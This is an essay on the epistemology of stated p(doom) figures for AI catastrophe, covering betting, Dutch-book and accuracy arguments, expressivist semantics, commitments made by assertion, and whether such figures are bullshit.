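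Other economists doubt that interest rates are such a good guide. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca, who built a model in which people differ from one another and AI raises growth from 2 to 11 per cent a year. In the model, the interest rate on safe loans fell almost to zero, and shares had to return over 20 percentage points more than safe loans to attract investors. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If it brings wonderful new products, for example, people might want to save up for them.

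Even if Chow and colleagues are right, we can't infer the market's p(doom) from interest rates, because a boom would raise them too. Professional investors also have the same trouble collecting as Yudkowsky would have had, since a bond trader who correctly bets on extinction will die before her bonus arrives. She also has a reason not to make the bet, because she will be fired if she is wrong.

### Cowen's challenge

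In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen quotes the journalist Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees some risk that it will kill everyone. Betting against the market would lose money in the first case and be pointless in the second. Cowen replies that Chivers could keep his shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, which pay out if share prices fall far enough. He thinks many of the bad scenarios include a panic well before everyone dies, when people could cash in their options. Since few people worried about AI buy puts, he suspects that deep down they don't expect things to be that bad.

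Whether he is right depends on the speaker's p(doom) and on how the disaster would unfold. Suppose a put option costs $5,000 a year and pays $100,000 in a crash. An ordinary crash has a 4 per cent chance of happening each year, so the put is worth $4,000 to someone who isn't worried about AI, and investors pay the other $1,000 for peace of mind. Mara puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 per cent over ten years, or about 2.2 per cent a year, and thinks half of such catastrophes would begin with a crash that left time to spend the money. The put is therefore worth about $5,100 to her. She could easily pass up a gain of $100, so if she doesn't buy the put, we can't infer that she doesn't believe her 20 per cent.

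The put would be worth about $17,000 to someone who is at 95 per cent over ten years and has the same view about crashes, so Cowen's challenge is much more serious for that person. But someone who expects a superintelligence to kill everyone suddenly, while share prices are still rising, would value the put at no more than $4,000 whatever their p(doom).

Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, says that people worried about AI safety have mostly told him to buy shares in companies such as Nvidia. They believe that AI will become enormously powerful and that this might lead to extinction, but only the first belief is much use to an investor. He finds it a little embarrassing that their financial advice is so hard to distinguish from an optimist's. Cowen isn't impressed by profits on Nvidia, because people who buy shares usually make money even when their theories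 are wrong. This objection applies equally to optimists who hold AI shares and say the risk is zero.

Caplan has made another bet, with Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, that avoids the problem of collecting. According to Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but doesn't know whether for better or worse. He wins $5,000 if something dramatic enough happens by the end of 2044. He could collect after a boom or after a disaster that people survived, so the bet is about how much AI will matter and is almost no evidence of his p(doom).

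Someone who wanted to reveal their credence as a number could publish the prices at which they would bet. Suppose a sceptic offers Mara $100 today in return for an inflation-adjusted repayment in four years if humanity survives, and she can borrow elsewhere at a real interest rate of 2 per cent. The most she should be willing to repay depends on her credence in extinction within those four years.

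| Credence in extinction within four years | Most she should agree to repay |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | $108.25 |
| 5% | $114 |
| 20% | $135 |
| 50% | $216 |
| 95% | $2,165 |

If she accepted $130 and refused $140, her credence would be between 17 and 23 per cent, provided she meant to repay and wasn't trying to make a point. The sceptic could publish a list too, and somebody who really believed 0.01 per cent should be happy to lend at $109. Nobody in these cases has published one. Each made one or two choices, which could at best show that their credence was above or below some threshold. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign leaves little doubt that he was seriously worried, but nobody could have worked out from it that his p(doom) was 70 or 80 per cent rather than 10.

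## Whether Dutch-book and coherence criticism applies to expressive figures

A list of betting prices would also let people check whether a speaker's credences are coherent. Theo, an invented podcast guest, gives a p(doom) of 25 per cent at the start of an interview. An hour later the host asks how sure he is that humanity will get through the century without an AI catastrophe, and he says 90 per cent, which brings the total of his two figures to 115 per cent.

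A bookmaker offers Theo two tickets. One pays $1 if AI causes a catastrophe by 2100, so 25 cents is a fair price to someone who puts the chance at 25 per cent. The other pays $1 if there is no catastrophe, and by Theo's figures it is worth 90 cents. (Nobody could collect after an extinction, so the catastrophe here is one that most people survive.) He buys both for $1.15. Exactly one of them will pay, so he gets $1 back and loses 15 cents whatever happens.

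The loss is always the difference between the figures' total and 100 per cent. A supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Bayesian epistemology gives the example of someone with a credence of 0.51 in a claim and 0.51 in its denial, who would pay $1.02 for tickets that are certain to return $1. If Theo's figures had added up to 85 per cent, the bookmaker would have bought the tickets from him instead, and Theo would again have lost 15 cents.

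### What the argument assumes

The philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned in passing, in an essay written in 1926, that a cunning bettor could make a book against anyone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed the idea in 1937. To use their argument against Theo, a critic has to assume four things:

1. The number Theo states is his credence.
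2. A credence of 25 per cent makes 25 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1, whether he is buying or selling.
3. If he thinks each of two bets is fair, he should think it fair to make both.
4. Something is wrong with credences that make a certain loss look fair.

Whenever someone's prices break the rules of probability, a bookmaker can find a set of bets at those prices that guarantees that person a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* adds the converse, which John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955. If the prices obey the rules, no such set of bets exists. Without the converse, Theo could reply that everyone is open to a guaranteed loss whatever prices they set, so he has no reason to change his.

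Philosophers usually leave out the assumption about stated numbers because they start with a person's credences, not with what the person said. Most of their disputes are about the other three. Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that someone could find each ticket fair and still refuse the pair after noticing that together they lose money. Theo could also refuse to bet at all, or never meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit him.

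Theo would make 15 cents for certain if a careless bookmaker bought the two tickets from him for $1.15. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book", and it seems as good an argument for being incoherent as the Dutch book is for being coherent. Hájek answers that sensible people accept bets that are better than fair as well as fair ones. Someone with credences of 20 and 80 per cent would sell the tickets for 25 and 90 cents and make the same 15 cents. She would never buy them at those prices, so only Theo can be made to lose for certain.

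*Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) rejects the practice of judging credences by the bets they lead to, and points out that credences also give rise to emotions and plans. Theo's credences might serve him well in the rest of his life even if they lose him 15 cents to a bookmaker, so that loss alone doesn't show that they are irrational.

Strict coherence can also be too demanding. Some versions of the rules require everyone to be certain of every logical truth. By that standard, Roman Yampolskiy should be certain whether his proofs about controlling AI are valid, because validity is a question of logic. He has said that one of them might contain a mistake, which is technically incoherent but obviously sensible. The same defense doesn't work for Theo, because it takes no skill in logic to see that there either will or won't be a catastrophe.

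### Leaving out the bookmaker

Christensen (1996), in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, argues that the flaw in incoherent beliefs does not depend on losing money. Ramsey and de Finetti defined degrees of belief by people's preferences between bets, which would make Theo's mistake a mistake in his preferences. Christensen considers beings who have beliefs about the world but no preferences, and so would never bet. There would surely still be something wrong with one who thought rain more likely than "rain or snow".

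Christensen's own version relies on the idea that a credence "sanctions" certain odds as fair. Someone who is two-thirds sure of a claim should, other things being equal, regard risking $200 to win $100 as a fair bet on it, even if he sensibly turns the bet down because he can't afford to lose $200. If a person's credences sanction odds that guarantee a loss, and anyone can work this out without knowing anything about the world, the fault must lie in the credences. Christensen admits that this argument isn't conclusive, but it does apply to people who never gamble.

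Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, bases his argument on accuracy instead of bets. He borrows Richard Jeffrey's distinction between guessing and estimating. A guess at how many hits a baseball player will get in ten attempts succeeds only if it is exactly right, while an estimate aims to be close, so 3.27 can be an excellent estimate even though nobody can get 3.27 hits. Joyce treats a credence as an estimate of a claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

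Theo's credences are further from the truth than they need to be. In Joyce's illustration, this distance is the Brier score, averaged over the two claims. The nearest coherent figure for a catastrophe is 17.5 per cent, halfway between the 25 per cent Theo gave and the 10 per cent his other answer implies.

| Credence in catastrophe and in no catastrophe | Penalty if there is a catastrophe | Penalty if there isn't |
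|---|---|---|
| 25% and 90% | 0.686 | 0.036 |
| 17.5% and 82.5% | 0.681 | 0.031 |

The coherent pair does better in both cases, so Theo can know in advance, without knowing anything about AI, that switching would make him more accurate. The argument shows only that his present figures are worse than some alternative, not that 17.5 is the right p(doom).

Joyce proves a similar result for every measure of accuracy that meets certain conditions, which critics have questioned. Patrick Maher objected in 2002 that they exclude the simplest measure, which adds up the distances from the truth. By that measure, Theo's error is 1.65 if there is a catastrophe and 0.35 if there isn't, the same as for someone who gives catastrophe 17.5% and no catastrophe 82.5%. No coherent pair of probabilities has a smaller error in both cases. But the simple measure rewards exaggeration, as would a tournament that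 paid forecasters a dollar times the probability they gave to what happened, and that is a good reason not to use it.

### From a stated number to a credence

Christensen and Joyce both draw conclusions about what Theo believes, but neither gives any reason to think the numbers he said on the podcast are his beliefs.

Joyce discusses this gap. De Finetti and the statistician Leonard Savage imagined a game in which a player gets a dollar, states some probabilities, and later pays back a penalty based on the Brier score. De Finetti sometimes wrote as though a person's credence simply was whatever number she would state in this game. Joyce compares this to defining temperature as whatever thermometers measure, when nobody can know in advance that thermometers measure anything important or that they will agree. He writes that it "takes an argument" to show that the stated numbers reveal credences.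 De Finetti's argument was that the Brier score rewards honesty in a player who cares only about money.

Podcast guests face no penalty for inaccurate answers, so Theo could tell a critic that he had just read some alarming news when he said 25 per cent, and that he really thinks the risk is about 10 per cent. If that is true, his credences were 10 and 90 per cent all along, and they were coherent even though he may have misled his listeners. They add up to 100, no bookmaker could use them to guarantee him a loss, and by Joyce's accuracy argument no other pair would be closer to the truth both if the catastrophe happens and if it doesn't.

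A critic therefore can't tell from the arithmetic of the two answers alone whether Theo is confused about probability or wasn't reporting a probability. The bookmaker's trick would help if Theo had to pay, because someone with a credence of 10 per cent would refuse to pay 25 cents for the first ticket.

### Expressing a credence

Philosophers of language also say that probability talk is expressive, but not in a sense that exempts Theo from coherence criticism. They are trying to explain what a sentence such as "There's a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe" means. One suggestion is that the speaker is describing her own state of mind. Moss (2015), in *On the semantics and pragmatics of epistemic vocabulary*, cites Jonathan Bennett's objection to a similar account of conditionals, that the speaker wants to convince people of the probability, not of the fact that she holds it. If Theo were only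 describing his mind, Yann LeCun could agree with him and still put the risk below 0.01 per cent.

Huw Price argued in the 1980s that people who say "probably" express a degree of belief without describing it. Similarly, a person who says "It's raining" expresses a belief about the weather without mentioning herself. Yalcin's *Bayesian Expressivism* (2012) develops this kind of view, mainly as a claim about what speakers do with a part of language. On such views, Theo's "25 per cent" expresses a credence of 0.25, so all of Christensen's and Joyce's requirements for credences apply to it.

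Philosophers often represent the meaning of "It's raining" by the set of possible worlds in which it is raining. Moss represents the meaning of a sentence about probability by a set of probability measures, which are complete, coherent assignments of probabilities. "There's a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe" would pick out all the assignments that give catastrophe 25 per cent, and "There's a 90 per cent chance of no catastrophe" would pick out those that give it 10 per cent. No assignment belongs to both sets, so Theo's answers contradict each other as plainly as "It's raining" and "It isn't". This shows that an expressive theory can count his answers as inconsistent without mentioning money. It doesn't prove that people ought to be coherent, because Moss's sets contain only coherent assignments to begin with.

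Hedging would help Theo a little. Moss imagines detectives discussing a masked murderer, with a few experts who think it is probably John and a majority who think it is probably Mary. An undecided detective could correctly say that it is not probably John, or that it *might be* probable that it's John, but saying both together would sound wrong. Similarly, if Theo is torn between pessimistic and optimistic researchers, he could say early in the interview that there might be a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, and an hour later that there is a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one. Each remark would be reasonable by itself, and they would clash obviously only if he joined them with "and".

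Another of Moss's examples shows that a bare percentage leaves out how much evidence supports it. Liem's father has seen the colour of Liem's shirt on 800 days, and it was green on 500 of them. A friend has seen it on eight days, and it was green on five. Both should be 62.5 per cent confident that it is green today, but only the father can comfortably say that green is *definitely* likely, because a few more days of observation would hardly change his confidence. Most people who state a p(doom) are more like the friend. Their figures must still be coherent, but they needn't defend them as firmly as the father could defend his.

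In the later *Probabilistic Knowledge*, Moss (2018) argues that a credence can amount to knowledge. Someone who is 40 per cent confident of rain may know that rain is 40 per cent likely, just as she might know that it rained yesterday. If so, a listener can fairly ask Theo whether his numbers add up and also how he knows. Few p(doom) figures would pass the second test, and coherence does not make a speaker any less likely to fail it.

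Other philosophers reject expressivism and think that people who state probabilities are describing something. Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, argue that a credence is an ordinary belief about how probable the evidence makes something. Wolfgang Schwarz explains that in their theory the truth of such a belief can vary with the point of view from which it is assessed, so it isn't tied to the believer's own evidence. Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, mentions the objection that animals and young children seem to be more or less confident of things without having a concept of probability.

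Coherence criticism applies to Theo on either view. If Buchanan and Dogramaci are right, he believes that the evidence makes catastrophe 25 per cent likely and its absence 90 per cent likely, which can't both be true. If Price, Yalcin and Moss are right, he has expressed incoherent credences.

### Venting alarm

In 1936 the philosopher A. J. Ayer compared moral words to exclamation marks. He argued that a person who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that you stole the money, and that "wrongly" adds a tone of horror. Some p(doom) figures may work like this. Mara's "twenty per cent" to her brother after a bad day added a tone of alarm, and Grady Booch's oxygen comparison seems to add one of scorn.

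The Dutch-book argument doesn't apply to an expressive p(doom) figure, because such a figure doesn't express a credence. Feelings don't have to add up to 100 per cent either. Someone can be both very frightened of an AI catastrophe and very hopeful of avoiding one without being inconsistent.

Anyone caught in a mistake could claim this exemption afterwards, but it holds only while the speaker doesn't use the number in a calculation. Suppose Theo goes on to say that a 25 per cent risk to eight billion people means two billion expected deaths. This is the same kind of calculation that Timothy Gowers did for the lives that mathematicians might save, and it depends on 25 per cent being a probability rather than a form of emphasis.

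Theo's incoherent figures give a wrong answer once he calculates with them, even without a bookmaker. If a catastrophe would kill everyone and everyone would otherwise live, then in a world of eight billion people his 25 per cent gives two billion expected deaths and his 90 per cent gives 7.2 billion expected survivors. Together that makes 9.2 billion people. The extra 1.2 billion are 15 per cent of the population, the same proportion as the 15 cents he lost on a dollar.

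People who compare the figure with another risk are also treating it as a probability. Geoffrey Hinton's comparison with boarding a bus that might crash makes sense only if his 10 per cent for AI is the same sort of quantity as the 10 per cent for the bus. Hinton may call his figure a warning and a wild guess, but the comparison commits him to a chance of roughly 80 to 90 per cent that things won't go that badly, and he has given no sign that he would object to that.

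When someone changes a figure because of the news, it is harder to tell whether the figure reports a belief or expresses alarm. If Theo reads that AI agents have broken into another company's computers and goes from 25 to 40 per cent, he may be treating the news as evidence. If so, he should think the break-in twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, because his odds have doubled from 1:3 to 2:3. But his figure may also have risen because the news alarmed him. Alarm fades as people get used to the news, whereas a credence should change only when more evidence arrives.

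What Theo said beforehand would help too. Christensen gives the example of a diner who thinks there is a 70 per cent chance of red wine tonight, and a 90 per cent chance if dinner is sausages. If she learns only that dinner is sausages, she should raise her figure to 90 per cent. If Theo had said last month that a break-in would raise his figure to 40 per cent, he would be using it as a probability, and people could ask why he had stayed at 25.

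Without a commitment like that, the coherence argument is much weaker against people who change their figures over time. Paul Christiano's answers swing between 33 and 66 per cent, so a bookmaker could buy a ticket from him for 33 cents when his figure is low and sell it back for 66 when it is high. But Christensen discusses the objection that beliefs held at different times needn't be consistent as simultaneous beliefs should be, because people may have good reason to distrust what they will think later. Defenders reply that the argument applies to a person's plan for changing their mind. Christiano never said he had such a plan, and he sensibly warned readers that his number was unstable.

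Someone who does arithmetic with a number doesn't always mean it as a probability. A father who says he has told his son a million times to shut the door might add that, at three seconds each, this has taken him 35 days. The sum is correct, but he is still joking. The better test is whether the speaker wants anyone to accept a conclusion because of the calculation. Theo does if he cites his figure of two billion deaths as a reason to fund a safety institute.

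A speaker can also use a figure as a probability without believing it. Someone arguing with LeCun might say that even a 0.01 per cent risk means 800,000 expected deaths. She doesn't have to believe the figure, but she has to keep using it until she finishes the argument. Similarly, a foundation that adopts 10 per cent for its budget must use 90 per cent for the chance of avoiding extinction, because otherwise its spreadsheets would get the number of people wrong. Ramsey and de Finetti's argument doesn't give the directors a reason to do this, since 10 per cent isn't their credence.

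### Alarm inside an "if"

People also use p(doom) figures in arguments that contain no arithmetic, such as this one:

- If there is a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, governments should stop the training of more powerful models.
- There is a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe.
- So governments should stop it.

LeCun could accept the opening line without being alarmed, because it only states what should happen *if* the risk is that high. So the words "25 per cent chance" can't be an expression of alarm there. If they express only alarm in the next line, their meaning has changed and the conclusion doesn't follow.

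Peter Geach made this objection to theories like Ayer's in the 1960s, crediting the logician Gottlob Frege with the underlying point. Geach's example was the claim that if tormenting the cat is bad, getting your little brother to do it is bad too. Someone who says this hasn't condemned anything. But if we add the premise that tormenting the cat is bad, it follows that getting your little brother to do it is bad, and this inference is valid only if "bad" means the same thing in both premises.

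The Frege–Geach problem also affects philosophers who think "25 per cent chance" expresses a credence, since a person who says "if there is a 25 per cent chance" hasn't expressed that credence. Rothschild (2012) argues in *Expressing Credences* that it is a problem for any reasonable account of how we ascribe judgements that come in degrees, not just for expressivists. Moss can answer it because the words can mean a set of probability measures whether or not anybody is asserting them, but an exclamation mark has no such meaning. Theo can therefore use his figure to vent alarm or as a premise for stopping AI development, but if he uses it as a premise, he has to accept the norms for probabilities.

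Even then he needs to be careful, because some familiar patterns of argument fail when they contain probabilities. Moss's theory is partly an attempt to explain why. Mara's figures provide an example:

- If somebody builds superintelligence by 2035, there is a 25 per cent chance that humans lose control by then.
- There is not a 25 per cent chance that humans lose control by 2035. (Mara puts it at 5.)
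- So nobody will build superintelligence by 2035.

This argument has the same form as "If it's raining, the street is wet; the street isn't wet; so it isn't raining", which is valid. Mara accepts both premises, but she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody *will* build superintelligence by 2035. The argument fails because 25 per cent is the risk if somebody builds it, while 5 per cent is the overall risk.

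### Norms for a figure that only expresses alarm

A p(doom) that only expresses alarm doesn't have to obey the laws of probability, but people can still criticise it in other ways, for example if it rises when the speaker has become less alarmed. It is similar to the 0 to 10 scale that hospitals use to ask patients about pain. A patient who says 8 doesn't have to account for the remaining 2 points, and isn't necessarily in twice as much pain as someone who says 4. But if she said 5 yesterday and says 8 today even though she feels better, she has used the scale wrongly.

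They can ask whether the alarm is fitting. In "The Moralistic Fallacy" (2000), Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson argue that an emotion fits its object if the object has the features the emotion attributes to it, as fear fits something dangerous. Whether the emotion is useful or decent to feel is a separate matter. A cruel joke may be funny even if it is wrong to laugh at it. Yampolskiy hopes that fear will stop people developing superintelligence, and LeCun complains that fear is harming the industry. Both may be right about the effects, but those effects are irrelevant to whether AI is dangerous enough to fear.

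Alarm can also be a fitting response but too strong or too weak. The appropriate degree depends on how bad the outcome would be as well as how likely it is, so a person who puts the chance of everyone dying at 2 per cent could reasonably be as frightened as Theo sounded when he said 25. Pointing out that 25 and 90 add up to more than 100 would not answer her fear. A critic would have to argue that the danger is smaller or less terrible than she thinks, and would need to know her credence to do so, even if she never meant to state one.

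It is easier to judge whether someone's fears are in the right order. Toby Ord puts the existential risk from AI far above the risk from nuclear war or asteroids. Someone who accepts his estimates and thinks the three outcomes equally bad, but fears asteroids most, has her fears in the wrong order, even though she has made no arithmetic mistake. It is also a mistake to be more alarmed by extinction through loss of control of AI than by extinction through AI of any kind, since the second includes the first. The AI Impacts surveys contain a similar reversal.

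People can lose money by acting on their alarm if they rank dangers in a circle. Suppose Theo is more alarmed by AI than by pandemics, by pandemics than by nuclear war, and by nuclear war than by AI. He has promised a donation to a group that works on nuclear war, and will pay a $1 fee to move it to any cause that alarms him more. He moves it to pandemics, then to AI, then back to nuclear war, which leaves the donation where it started and Theo $3 poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* argues that money pumps fail to prove irrationality for the same reasons Dutch books do, but Theo would probably still want to know which danger alarms him most.

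Scorn also has to fit its object. If Booch meant his image of oxygen molecules only to mock the worry about AI, he can't be criticized for claiming more certainty than anyone could have. But mockery fits only silly worries, and a worry can be mistaken without being silly. If Booch would take a one in a million chance of an asteroid strike seriously enough to pay for telescopes, he could fairly mock the fear of AI only if he thought the danger was much smaller than that.

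## Whether speakers can fairly be held to figures they did not mean as estimates

A speaker may mean a figure only to express alarm, but listeners have to go by what they hear. Jake Gold's complaint about Evan Hubinger's post concerns those listeners, who he argues will take any stated probability to imply both expertise and evidence. Epidemiologists who gave estimates during the Covid pandemic had earlier outbreaks to compare with, but AI researchers have nothing similar. Amanda Shendruk, who called the figure a hunch with a percent sign, similarly argues that only the speaker's reputation supports an expert's p(doom), so the public has no method to check and has to trust the source.

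In the slides for a 2023 talk, *Intelligence is not enough*, the engineer Bryan Cantrill mocked somebody who had put the risk of extinction at 5 per cent "with zero methodology". In his September 2026 essay "The contagion of fear", quoted in Willison (2026), he argues that experts "implicitly hold the public's trust" and should be most careful when they raise an alarm. He says he learned this when he was young, after causing needless panic among less technical people.

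Gold wants AI researchers to keep warning people but leave out the numbers. That wouldn't satisfy Cantrill, whose essay objects that Jacob Coxon mentioned bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure without being an expert on either. Coxon had given no percentage. A warning without a number also leaves people guessing how big the risk is.

Gold also points out that Hubinger graduated only in 2019, but a longer career wouldn't help if, as Gold says, no field can predict extinction by AI. Geoffrey Hinton has worked on neural networks since the 1970s, and his figure of 10 per cent is based on no more data than Hubinger's.

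It is more useful to ask which parts of a claim the speaker's expertise covers. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus does this for Coxon in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He thinks Coxon is in a good position to describe what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe, but that some of Coxon's other claims are speculative or outside his field. Similarly, Hubinger is well placed to say that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but his 10 per cent figure also depends on how governments and rival companies behave, which he has no special knowledge of. Yann LeCun's figure of less than 0.01 per cent depends on the same things, and he is no better placed to judge them.

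### What a speaker takes on by stating a figure

Suppose an AI researcher called Nadia says on television, "There's a 20 per cent chance that AI wipes us out." A viewer, Joan, is so worried that she gives £500 to a campaign to stop AI development. A week later a journalist asks Nadia where the 20 per cent came from, and she replies that it was only a figure of speech.

Some philosophers would say that speakers who assert a figure cannot later disown it by explaining that they did not mean it as an estimate. In their view, asserting something commits you to it publicly, whatever you have in mind. Shapiro (2018), in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, traces this idea to Charles Sanders Peirce, who compared assertions to affidavits. Someone who swears an affidavit accepts a penalty if it turns out to be false. Peirce thought that everyone who asserts something takes a similar risk, though they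 usually stand to lose only some of their reputation for truthfulness.

Robert Brandom's account adds a duty to answer challenges. If someone has good reason to question Nadia's assertion, she has to support it, show that the challenge fails or take the assertion back. She has also permitted other people to repeat it. Joan can tell her brother that there is a 20 per cent chance of extinction and, if he objects, refer him to Nadia.

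One of Shapiro's examples shows that accepting a penalty for being wrong is different from owing people reasons. A detective says he will eat his hat if Smith turns out not to be guilty. If someone asks for his reasons, he can perhaps reply, "Just wait and you'll see." Nadia can't say that, because waiting will never show whether 20 per cent was right. Peirce's penalty therefore gives her hardly any reason to be careful, which makes it more important that she can give reasons now.

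*Intention and commitment in speech acts* (Harris, 2019) describes another version of the theory, Bart Geurts's, in which a commitment is always to somebody. When Nadia makes her assertion, she commits to Joan that she will act consistently with it. Joan may rely on the assertion and hold Nadia responsible for the consequences if it turns out to be false. Geurts thinks people can have such commitments without realising it, so Nadia can't escape hers by explaining what she was privately thinking.

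Nadia can still take the figure back. If she says, "I shouldn't have said 20, because I had no good basis for it," she no longer has to defend the number, and Joan knows not to rely on it. Calling the number a figure of speech instead would imply that Nadia never claimed anything and that Joan misunderstood her.

### If the speaker's intention decides

Harris rejects Geurts's theory and thinks the speaker's intention determines what she has done. On this view, to assert something is to try to make somebody believe it, partly by letting them see that you are trying to. This has the advantage of explaining misunderstandings. If someone tells a driver "you mustn't park here" only to describe the local bylaws, she hasn't given an order, even if the driver takes it as one.

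This partly protects people whose words get distorted. If Nadia had said, "I'm plucking a number out of the air, but 20 per cent," and the broadcaster had cut the first half, it would be unfair to hold her to the figure. Paul Christiano likewise isn't to blame for the headline about a 50 per cent chance of "doom", which left out what he had meant by the number.

But Nadia's intention doesn't excuse her much, because viewers couldn't have recognised a figure of speech from anything she said. Someone who complains of waiting a million years for a table can count on her friends to understand, but 20 per cent is an ordinary figure for an AI researcher to believe. If Nadia had thought about it for a moment, she would have known that most viewers would take it as her estimate.

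Harris also thinks that intentions can create commitments, and gives an example based on Michael Bratman's work. Two people are baking a cake, and one asks the other to cream the butter while secretly planning to do it himself. The other can fairly complain, because they were supposed to be working together. Harris treats a conversation meant to inform people as the same kind of joint project. Anyone who asserts something she doesn't believe works against the project, and anyone who only pretends to take part deceives the others.

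Viewers watch expert interviews to learn something, and Nadia knew that. So on Harris's view, Joan can still complain if Nadia gave a number she didn't believe. The dispute between Harris and Geurts matters more when the speaker made an honest mistake about how people would understand her. Geurts could still hold her to the figure, while Harris could say she never made the claim they heard. Either way, she should correct the misunderstanding once she finds out about it.

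### Retreating to a safer claim

Speakers can benefit from being unclear about what they mean. In "The logic of indirect speech" (2008), Steven Pinker, Martin Nowak and James Lee consider a speeding driver who hints at a bribe to a police officer. A corrupt officer takes the bribe and lets him go, while an honest one gives him a ticket but can't prove that he offered a bribe. If he had offered it openly, the honest officer would have arrested him, and if he had said nothing, either officer would have given him a ticket. An expert can do something similar with a p(doom) by letting the public take it as an estimate and telling sceptical colleagues that she was speaking loosely.

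The vagueness of "doom" also helps speakers do this. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord both define existential risk to include, besides extinction, any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. For example, humanity might survive comfortably in the solar system while AI systems take over billions of galaxies that people could otherwise have reached. That could count as an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, but many people wouldn't call it doom.

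Suppose Nadia thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction, an 85 per cent chance that people survive but AI permanently takes nearly everything beyond the solar system, and a 10 per cent chance that humanity keeps its full potential. She could defend a p(doom) of 5 per cent if "doom" means only extinction, or 90 per cent if it also includes losing most of that potential.

| Stated p(doom) | What listeners may conclude | Her defence if somebody challenges her |
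|---|---|---|
| 5% | Humanity will almost certainly keep control of its future | She meant only extinction |
| 90% | AI will probably kill everyone | She meant any drastic loss of potential |

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this manoeuvre after the motte-and-bailey castle, whose owners lived in a pleasant but exposed courtyard (the bailey) and retreated to a fortified mound (the motte) when attacked. People can use the manoeuvre to reassure the public as easily as to frighten it.

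It is easy to accuse someone of this unfairly when a term has more than one meaning. Ben Mann, who co-founded Anthropic, has put his "x-risk" probability at 0 to 10 per cent. Under Bostrom's definition, that would make him very optimistic, because he would be at least 90 per cent sure that humanity will avoid any drastic loss of potential. But many people use "x-risk" to mean extinction, including Gowers, who says at the start of his essay on the subject that he means extinction by AI. If Mann does too, his figure is unremarkable.

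Hubinger has also given two very different figures. *'P(doom)' Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* (Wright, 2026) reports that he once put existential risk from AI at around 80 per cent. His September post said more than 10 per cent, but only for every human dying within ten years. The earlier figure covered a broader set of outcomes with no such deadline, so he could believe both.

To show that a speaker has retreated, a critic needs evidence that he uses one meaning to win support and switches to another when challenged. An executive would be doing this if he told legislators that his 5 per cent made new laws unnecessary, then admitted under questioning that he expected AI to take control and that his figure covered only extinction. A campaigner would be doing it if she told a rally that everyone had a 90 per cent chance of dying, then later explained that most of the 90 per cent referred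 to humanity losing the chance to settle other galaxies.

### Whether p(doom) is bullshit

Shendruk also calls p(doom) "bullshit", because nobody has measured or calculated anything. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the word a more precise meaning in his 1986 essay "On Bullshit". For Frankfurt, a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true and hides this from his audience, unlike a liar, who pays attention to the truth because he wants to lead people away from it.

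In one of Frankfurt's examples, Fania Pascal, a friend of Ludwig Wittgenstein, told him after having her tonsils out that she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein was disgusted and replied that she didn't know what a run-over dog felt like. Frankfurt suggests that he objected to her describing a feeling without caring whether the description was accurate. Most people would find his reply absurdly harsh, since she only meant that she felt awful. Joan has a better reason to complain than Wittgenstein did, because she had no way of knowing that Nadia was only expressing a feeling.

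A lack of data isn't enough to make a p(doom) bullshit by Frankfurt's definition. Someone with very little evidence, even someone who admits to guessing, can still try hard to get the answer right. Christiano did the opposite of bullshitting when he told readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, because he showed them how little he knew.

A speaker who calls a number a guess may still not care about the truth. A podcast guest might say 30 per cent because it sounds serious, or 1 per cent because it sounds sensible. Either way, the guest is bullshitting if they let listeners think they have considered the question. Asking what the host means by "doom" before answering is a good sign, because nobody can try to answer a question truthfully without knowing what it means.

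Frankfurt distinguishes bullshit from a "bull session," in which people try out opinions to hear how they sound and everyone understands that nobody has to stand by them. Some p(doom) figures people exchange at parties are probably like this. The guests aren't deceiving one another, but anyone who later quotes the numbers as expert estimates will mislead people who weren't there.

### Reasons to be lenient

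Frankfurt thought that people can't avoid bullshit when circumstances require them to talk about things they don't understand. Interviewers who insist on a p(doom) put their guests in that position, and guests who resist may be assigned a number anyway. According to Wright, Sam Altman has said he has "never known how to put an exact number on p(doom)", but Shendruk's table of p(doom) figures lists him at above 0 per cent. Emmett Shear tried to express his uncertainty by saying 5 to 50 per cent, but that range was too wide to count under the rules of Manifold's market on his p(doom).

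Refusing to answer can also make people suspicious. In experiments published in 2016, Leslie John, Kate Barasz and Michael Norton found that observers trusted people less if they declined to answer personal questions, and often preferred people who admitted to questionable behaviour. Those questions were about private conduct, so the results may not apply to a scientist who says that nobody knows the answer. But they suggest why a guest might prefer a bad guess to silence, especially if she works for an AI company and viewers already suspect her of hiding something.

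Most people have also never practised giving probabilities and finding out how accurate they were. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that up to an hour of training made participants in forecasting tournaments 6 to 11 per cent more accurate. Researchers can't check a p(doom) against an outcome as they could the tournament forecasts, so nobody can say how much training would improve it. But it would be unreasonable to expect an untrained guest on live television to distinguish between 15 and 20 per cent.

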